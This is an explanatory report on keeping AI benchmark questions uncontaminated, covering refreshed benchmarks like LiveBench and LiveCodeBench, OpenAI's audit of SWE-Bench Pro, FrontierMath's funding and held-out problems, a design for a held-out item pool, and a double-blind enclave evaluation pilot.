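Evaluators can regularly replace questions instead of keeping them secret, using material newer than the models. LiveBench takes its questions from recent mathematics competitions, scientific papers, news articles and datasets. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence behind state-of-the-art claims, LiveBench's makers replace about a sixth of the questions each month, so the whole benchmark changes in roughly six months.

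This makes scores from different dates hard to compare. If the oldest questions are always replaced first, two versions of LiveBench three months apart share half their questions, and versions six months apart share none. A model that scored 74% in July may be no better than one that scored 70% in April, because the questions added since April may be easier. If the older model is still available, the evaluator can test it on the July questions, or they can use the questions both versions share to adjust for the difference in difficulty. The shared questions have been public longer than the new ones, so they are more likely to have leaked.

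LiveCodeBench collects programming problems from contest websites and records when each one appeared, so evaluators can limit a model's test to problems published after its training data ended. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving model-written code, notes that GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model did worse on problems published after their cutoff dates.

The protection lasts only as long as someone keeps adding problems. The sixth version of LiveCodeBench has 1,055 problems, from May 2023 to April 2025. *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, still used it in September 2026 and restricted its test to a recent window to reduce overlap with training data. The benchmark has no such window for a model whose training data run into 2026. *Beyond Passing Tests* regards that version as useful only for comparison with earlier work. LiveCodeBench Pro, a harder offshoot,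 published new problems every quarter, ending with the set for July to September 2025. An evaluator who wants clean problems for a 2026 model has to collect them from later contests. Two other programming benchmarks, SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live, are still adding tasks.

A drop after the cutoff date doesn't prove contamination either, because contest problems have become harder over time. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) accounts for this with control models whose cutoff falls outside the test period. A control model's possible exposure to the problems doesn't change at the tested model's cutoff, so any drop in its score there should reflect harder problems. The evaluator can subtract that drop from the tested model's drop, as with the reference models used to measure how much harder a new form is.

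Refilling is cheapest when nobody has to write questions or answers. Tan, Li and Shen (2026), in *Uncheatable Eval*, measure how well a model predicts newly published text. A model that gives each successive token a high probability can encode the text in fewer bits, so they define the compression rate as

100 × bits needed / (8 × length in bytes)

A 1,000-byte article is 8,000 bits long. If a model can encode it in 600 bits, the compression rate is 7.5%, and a lower rate means better prediction. The collection for July 2026 has 500 samples in each of 14 categories, including news, fiction, scientific papers and code, and was used to test 80 models.

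Models that compress better tend to score higher on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, but someone choosing a model to solve problems would still need to test it on problems. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that recent publication doesn't guarantee a clean test. A news article from July may repeat paragraphs from an old one. Text from one month may also be more predictable than text from another, so compression rates are comparable only between models that compressed the same text.

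### Unused items can still be bad items

SWE-Bench Pro was meant to improve on SWE-bench Verified, the programming benchmark that OpenAI abandoned in February 2026. It uses private code and code under copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms, to limit exposure. OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro. Leading models' scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

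OpenAI then audited those tasks. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) dates the results to July 2026, five months after the recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter first flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then examined each one repeatedly in its own software environment, and a researcher made the final judgement. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task. The agents and researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

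Three of the faults can lower scores by making a correct solution fail: tests that require details the task description never mentions, descriptions that leave out requirements the tests enforce, and descriptions that point to the wrong behaviour. A fourth fault, tests that check too little, raises scores by letting an incomplete solution pass. The engineers chose this fault as the main one for 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents and researcher chose it for 4.1%.

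These figures cast doubt on the score of 80.3%. Excluding tasks whose tests check too little, 23% to 25% of the benchmark's tasks have faults that can make a correct solution fail. A model that failed all of these and solved everything else would score 75% to 77%, so the best model must have passed roughly 30 tasks despite such faults. It may have worked out the missing requirements from the surrounding code or remembered the original solution. Ganhotra quotes release notes for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in which OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged signs of memorisation on SWE-Bench Pro.

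The true share of broken tasks could be higher than 30%, because the engineers reviewed only the tasks the filter had flagged, not the other 445. As Ganhotra complains, OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each task, so other evaluators can't rescore models on only the sound ones.

Many of these faults arose because the tasks weren't written as test items. A script collected them from the histories of software projects, where programmers had written the tests to check one particular change. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write benchmark tasks from scratch. Review before release would catch many unstated requirements. A tryout would catch others, since an item that strong models fail as often as weak ones is probably flawed.

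### A specification for a held-out pool

Suppose an evaluator wants to test how well leading models solve math problems, twice a year for three years, mostly through developers' interfaces. A pool of 2,000 items, divided into ten forms of 200, would be a reasonable start.

**Strata.** The blueprint has five topics and four levels of difficulty, which makes 20 strata. Each form takes ten items from each stratum, so the pool needs 100 items per stratum. Apartsin and Aperstein build a similar minimum into their question generator. They also report how many items each stratum actually received, which is worth copying because the hardest strata are the most likely to fall short.

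A pool of 2,000 items requires 2,500 drafts if 20% are lost in the tryout, and nearly 2,900 if 30% are lost. On a 200-item form, a score of 70% has a standard error of 3.2 points. If two models take the same form and get different results on 20% of the items, the gap between their scores has a 95% margin of about 6 points. Halving that margin would take 800 items per form, and the pool would then supply only two complete forms instead of ten, so more precise scores leave the evaluator with fewer tests made of unused questions.

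**Tryout.** The evaluator tries out the items only on people who have agreed to keep them secret and on models running on its own machines. These models may be weaker than those it will later test, so the difficulty of the hardest items will be uncertain. The evaluator assigns the surviving items to forms at random within each stratum. The local models take all ten forms, which lets the evaluator equate the forms without sending anything to a developer.

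**Forms.** The ten forms have four uses.

| Number of forms | Use |
|---|---|
| 6 | One for each half-yearly round |
| 2 | Reserves, in case a form leaks or proves faulty |
| 1 | A published sample, so that every developer can learn the format |
| 1 | A control form that stays sealed until the final round |

In the final round, models take the five used forms and two unused ones, the sixth form and the control form. Suppose a model scores 84% on the 1,000 used items and 76% on the 400 new ones. The 95% margin of error on the difference is about 5 points, so the 8-point gap would be good evidence that earlier exposure had inflated the score on the used forms.

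Each form takes at most 40 items from templates, with no more than two from any one template, and each template is used in only one form. Ten forms with 40 such items each therefore need at least 200 templates, more than three times as many as the largest project in Sommer and Arendasy's review had. Using each template in only one form gives up much of the saving that makes templates attractive.

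**Reuse.** In each round, all developers' models take the same form, as many times as the evaluator needs to average out random variation. After that, the evaluator may count a score on the form as uncontaminated only if the model's training ended before its developer first received the form. If the developer won't disclose when training ended, the evaluator treats the form as used. A used form never goes back into the reserve.

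**Retirement.** The evaluator removes an item at once if its answer key is wrong, its wording leaves out something the marking requires, or its text appears in public. If strong models do no better on an item than weak ones, reviewers examine it before removing it, because a sound item can occasionally produce that result by chance. After any removal, the evaluator recalculates every model's score on the remaining items. If more than ten items in a form have leaked, the evaluator replaces the whole form with a reserve. Ten leaked items are 5% of the form, and if prior exposure adds 35 points on each, they raise the total score by 1.75 points, about half the standard error.

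## Keeping test questions secret and results trusted

Keeping test questions secret protects them from developers but also stops outsiders from checking them. OpenAI could find the faults in SWE-Bench Pro because anyone can download its public tasks. When an evaluator hides a test, everyone else has to trust that the answer key is right, that the questions measure what the evaluator claims, and that no developer saw them early.

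A private test can contain many errors. Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, in November 2024 and has kept almost all of it private. In June 2026 Epoch released a second version to address errors in 42% of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Publishing the problems would have let many more mathematicians look for errors, though it might not have exposed them sooner, since SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks also had many faults.

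### New York's truth-in-testing law

In 1979 New York passed a "truth in testing" law. From 1980, it required companies that ran admissions tests for colleges and graduate schools to release the questions that counted towards the score soon after students got their results. They also had to release the accepted answers and the rules for converting raw scores into reported ones.

Disclosure let students find mistakes. In 1981 a Florida student, Daniel Lowen, challenged the official answer to a PSAT geometry question after seeing the released answers. The question asked how many faces a solid would have if it were made by gluing a triangular pyramid to a square one. The official answer was seven, but Lowen showed that two pairs of faces lie in the same plane and each pair merges into one face, which leaves five. The test's owners raised about 240,000 scores.

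Releasing test questions increased the need for new forms, because the released questions were no longer secret. Suppose a programme tests on six dates a year, uses each form three times and puts 100 questions on a form. It needs two new forms a year, or 250 draft questions if a fifth of them fail in the tryout. If it has to release every form after one use, it needs six forms and 750 drafts. Test makers responded partly by offering fewer dates in New York. The owner of the medical school admission test won an injunction that let it keep its questions secret.

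The law covered only questions that counted toward the score, so a programme could still hide anchor items in an unscored part of the test and use them to equate the next form. The law suited paper tests better than adaptive ones, where releasing one student's questions would reveal some of the questions that later students get.

### Private questions and a public design

In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues propose keeping the questions private and publishing the reasoning behind the test. They divide a benchmark into content and design. The content is the questions, the answer key, the rule for marking answers and the formula that combines the marks into a score. The design is the construct the benchmark is meant to measure and the evidence that its scores measure it.

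One of their models is the SAT. The College Board keeps live questions secret and supervises the test sessions, but it publishes the test's specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades for different groups of students. Not all SAT questions have stayed secret, since the New York law made many used ones public.

Their other main precedent is NIST's Face Recognition Vendor Test. Companies submit their software, and NIST runs it on photographs it keeps secret, often after the evaluation ends as well. NIST publishes its procedures and each product's error rates, including how often the software matches two different people or fails to match two pictures of the same person. It has also reported how these errors vary between demographic groups.

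This arrangement works because the companies hand over their software and NIST has no product of its own to sell. Developers of leading language models rarely hand over theirs, so an evaluator usually has to send them the questions. Truong and colleagues conclude that AI benchmarks need stricter secrecy than the SAT does.

They also draw on economic models to argue that hiding part of the scoring can discourage gaming. In work by Ederer, Holden and Meyer, a person who doesn't know which measure will count most has a reason to work on all of them. Suppose a developer can raise its model's programming score by 10 points, its mathematics score by 10, or each by 5. If the developer knows that programming counts for 80% of the total, it will work only on programming and gain 8 points overall. If it knows only that one of the two subjects will count for 80%, working on one gains either 8 points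 or 2, while splitting the effort guarantees 5, so a cautious developer will split it. This would help with the kind of score inflation Koretz found in schools, where teachers neglected topics that the test left out.

The proposal is less clear about marking. Truong and colleagues count the marking rule as content, which they want kept private, but they also want evaluators to explain how they derive scores. Outsiders especially need to see the marking rule, because many of the faults in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro were in the tests that decided whether a solution passed. An evaluator could publish the marking rules with a few sample questions and hide only the weights until the results come out.

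Developers can also learn what to practise from a public design, so keeping the questions secret doesn't prevent coaching for the task.

### Who can leak or favour

The people who write the questions may later work for a developer or use the same idea in a published paper. A funder can ask for the questions in return for its money. A developer receives the questions whenever an evaluator tests its model through the developer's interface. Even without a leak, a developer can gain an advantage by testing many versions of its model and publishing the best result.

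The evaluator may also have a reason to favour some of the companies it ranks. Truong and colleagues give the example of Scale AI, which runs private leaderboards called SEAL and also sells training data to AI developers. Its clients could score higher because the data they bought resemble the tests, even if Scale never shares a test question.

### FrontierMath's funding and its held-out problems

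OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a benchmark that would be used to test its own models. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. OpenAI had the statements and solutions for all but 50 problems, which Epoch was still finalising as a held-out set. OpenAI would receive only the statements for those 50. Epoch may test any company's models and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else, which limits independent checks.

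Epoch also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, and got it only after announcing the benchmark, in time for the launch of OpenAI's o3 model. It explained OpenAI's access to the problems only later. Many of the mathematicians who had written the problems didn't know an AI company was paying, although the contract allowed Epoch to tell them.

The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* urged Epoch to get the agreement in writing and offered an even bet that OpenAI would refuse. The dispute didn't establish that OpenAI had misused the problems. But o3 set its record before the held-out set was ready, so Epoch could not yet use it to check the result.

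Epoch has since used its held-out material to look for inflated scores. Before the June 2026 revision, FrontierMath had 290 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 48 harder ones in Tier 4. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports how much of this material OpenAI had. In Tiers 1–3, OpenAI had every problem statement and 237 of the solutions, and Epoch held out the other 53 solutions. In Tier 4, OpenAI had 28 problems with their solutions, and Epoch held out the other 20 entirely. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports the results for GPT-5.2 Pro.

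| Model and tier | Score where OpenAI had the solutions | Score on the held-out set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

Epoch saw no evidence of overfitting in the first result and found neither of the GPT-5.4 Pro differences statistically significant. But the held-out sets are too small to rule out moderate inflation. In Tiers 1–3, with 53 held-out problems and 237 others, the gap has a 95% margin of error of about 15 points, so the observed 10-point gap could be chance or a real advantage.

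The Tier 4 results don't settle the matter either, because easier held-out problems could have hidden an advantage on the others. Scores from other companies' models would help, because those companies had neither set of solutions. If their models also did about 30 points better on the held-out problems, the gap would reflect a difference in difficulty.

The second version has 338 problems, of which Epoch has published 12. OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of it, which Epoch describes only as a subset. That access now matters less for Tier 4 scores. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised tier, which is 40 of its 41 private problems. The model therefore missed at most one of the problems whose solutions OpenAI lacked, so access to the other solutions can't explain much of its success.

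Even the held-out problems are not completely secret. Epoch tested GPT-5.2 Pro by entering the Tier 4 problems on the ChatGPT website, which sent the text of all 20 held-out problems to OpenAI's servers. Whether OpenAI could use them depended on how it handled that text, which Epoch could not check from outside.

### The double-blind pilot of August 2026

Google DeepMind and several partners have tried a technical solution, described in *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026). In the test, the evaluator keeps its questions from the developer and the developer keeps its model from the evaluator. The partners included the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit auditor; Singapore's AI Safety Institute; and OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes privacy software.

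The method uses a secure enclave, a protected environment inside a computer. The chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory with a key that it creates at the start and destroys at the end, so the company that runs the computer cannot read the contents. The chip also signs a hash of the enclave's software, a short string of characters that changes if the software changes. Before sending in secret material, anyone can compare this hash with that of the software they expect.

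An enclave normally protects one customer from a cloud company, but here it has to protect two customers from each other. Both want to bring in secret code as well as secret data, and the developer's code could, for example, copy the questions and send them out. The designers therefore let each side hide parts of its code, provided that the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list. The list includes operations such as adding two arrays of numbers and excludes anything that can reach the network.

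The full procedure has seven steps:

1. The developer prepares its model and the code that runs it, and the evaluator prepares its questions and its own code.
2. One side starts the enclave and pays for it. This side can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
3. Both sides request the signed fingerprint and check it.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, either side can upload a mock model or mock questions for the other to practise with.
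5. Both sides upload the real material, with any secret code blacked out.
6. Each side reviews the code it can see, receives confirmation that the hidden parts keep to the approved list, and gives its approval.
7. The enclave runs the test and releases the results to whichever side the two have agreed on.

The pilot used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small commercial model. AVERI tested it on questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark owned by the industry consortium MLCommons. The questions covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm, and no model had ever processed them. Singapore's institute ran a separate test with its own private prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* adds that the enclave hid the model's responses, as well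 as the prompts, from Google. An earlier trial in 2024, with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, used only public material, including the old model GPT-2.

### What the evaluators still had to trust

The hardware protects the questions only if the cloud company and the chip maker don't collude. In the pilot, the cloud company was Google, which also owned the model. An evaluator worried about Google therefore had to trust the chip makers and the rest of the system.

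Trask and colleagues admit three gaps in that system. Rewriting Gemini to use only open-source components would have been too much work, so some of its code was neither inspected nor on the approved list, which AVERI knew and accepted. Outsiders couldn't check the enclave's operating system by rebuilding it and comparing fingerprints, because each build includes private signing keys. Google's own services signed and verified the report containing the fingerprint.

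Given these gaps, the pilot did not remove the need to trust Google. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) therefore go too far in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* when they state without qualification that Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts. The pilot did make it much harder for Google to get the prompts, especially by accident, and accidents are a large part of the problem. In an ordinary test, the prompts may end up in a log that someone later adds to the training data, but the enclave leaves no such log if its software works as intended.

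The procedure also doesn't show that the uploaded model is the one the company sells. An evaluator could give both models the same harmless questions and compare their answers, but a close match would not prove that the models are identical.

The secure hardware adds less than 5% computing overhead, according to NVIDIA measurements that Trask and colleagues cite. Legal agreements and code review took more effort. The pilot ran on a single graphics processor, and the researchers have not yet extended the method to the largest models, which need many machines.

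The pilot tested a way of protecting questions, but the public learned little about Gemini from it. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI graded the answers from its own test, gave Google a confidential report and published no safety score, so outsiders had no result to check. AVERI took no payment for the work and refuses cash from leading AI companies, though it accepts free use of their models, including Google DeepMind's.

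If the remaining gaps can be closed, a pool of questions would last much longer. Evaluators normally treat a test form as used once a developer's interface has received it, but they could reuse a form that stays inside an enclave to test later models. They would still have to restrict the scores they report to limit adaptive overfitting.

### Whether private tests last longer

Secrecy might also be expected to keep a benchmark useful for longer. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, tested this on 60 language-model benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when its scores can no longer separate the best models and those models are close to the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. Their index compares the gap between the first and fifth models, s₁ − s₅, with the standard error of that gap, SE:

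R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

saturation index = e^(−R²)

The index is close to 1 when the top five models are nearly level and close to 0 when they are far apart. Twenty-nine of the 60 benchmarks scored at least 0.7, which the researchers count as high saturation. Older benchmarks and those with fewer questions tended to be more saturated. Private benchmarks were no less saturated than public ones, and Akhtar and colleagues advise against relying on hidden questions alone to prevent saturation.

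Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so moving one of them across the threshold would change the private group's saturation rate by 25 percentage points. A study this small could easily miss a real benefit.

The index also depends heavily on how it counts questions. Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error with the square root of the number of questions, so that a few huge benchmarks don't dominate the results. Suppose the best model scores 90% on 400 questions and the fifth-best scores 86%. Their method counts the 400 questions as 20 and gives an index of 0.86, which is highly saturated. Counting all 400 gives 0.05, which is barely saturated. When they switched to the full number of questions, the order of the benchmarks changed little, but only 18.3% stayed in the same category.

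Even a larger study of this kind would provide little evidence about inflation. If all the leading models really master a task, their scores will bunch near the top however well the evaluator has guarded the questions. Akhtar and colleagues make this point and regard such saturation as a sign of progress. Contamination can even make a benchmark look less saturated, because a model trained on the questions may score well above its rivals. Two of the researchers, Reuel and Koyejo, also worked on the proposal for private content and public design. The two papers are compatible, since hiding the questions can prevent inflated scores without keeping the test difficult.

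### Answers that become public

A question can stop being a fair test even if everyone keeps it secret, because somebody may publish the answer for other reasons. Epoch AI encountered this problem in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), when it asked models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently developed. Two models that had not seen the human method achieved only 15% (GPT-5.6 Sol) and 2% (Claude Fable 5) of its gain, despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments.

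Two newer models scored higher, but both had prior knowledge of the method. Their higher scores could reflect greater research skill, that knowledge, or both. Neither model fully solved the task, so prior knowledge was evidently not enough to reproduce the method's full benefit.

An answer may even have been public before anyone wrote the question. When Epoch tested GPT-5.4 Pro, the model solved a Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved. It appeared to have found a 2011 paper, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work.

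For tasks based on new research, an evaluator has to record both when the answer became public and when each developer received the question.
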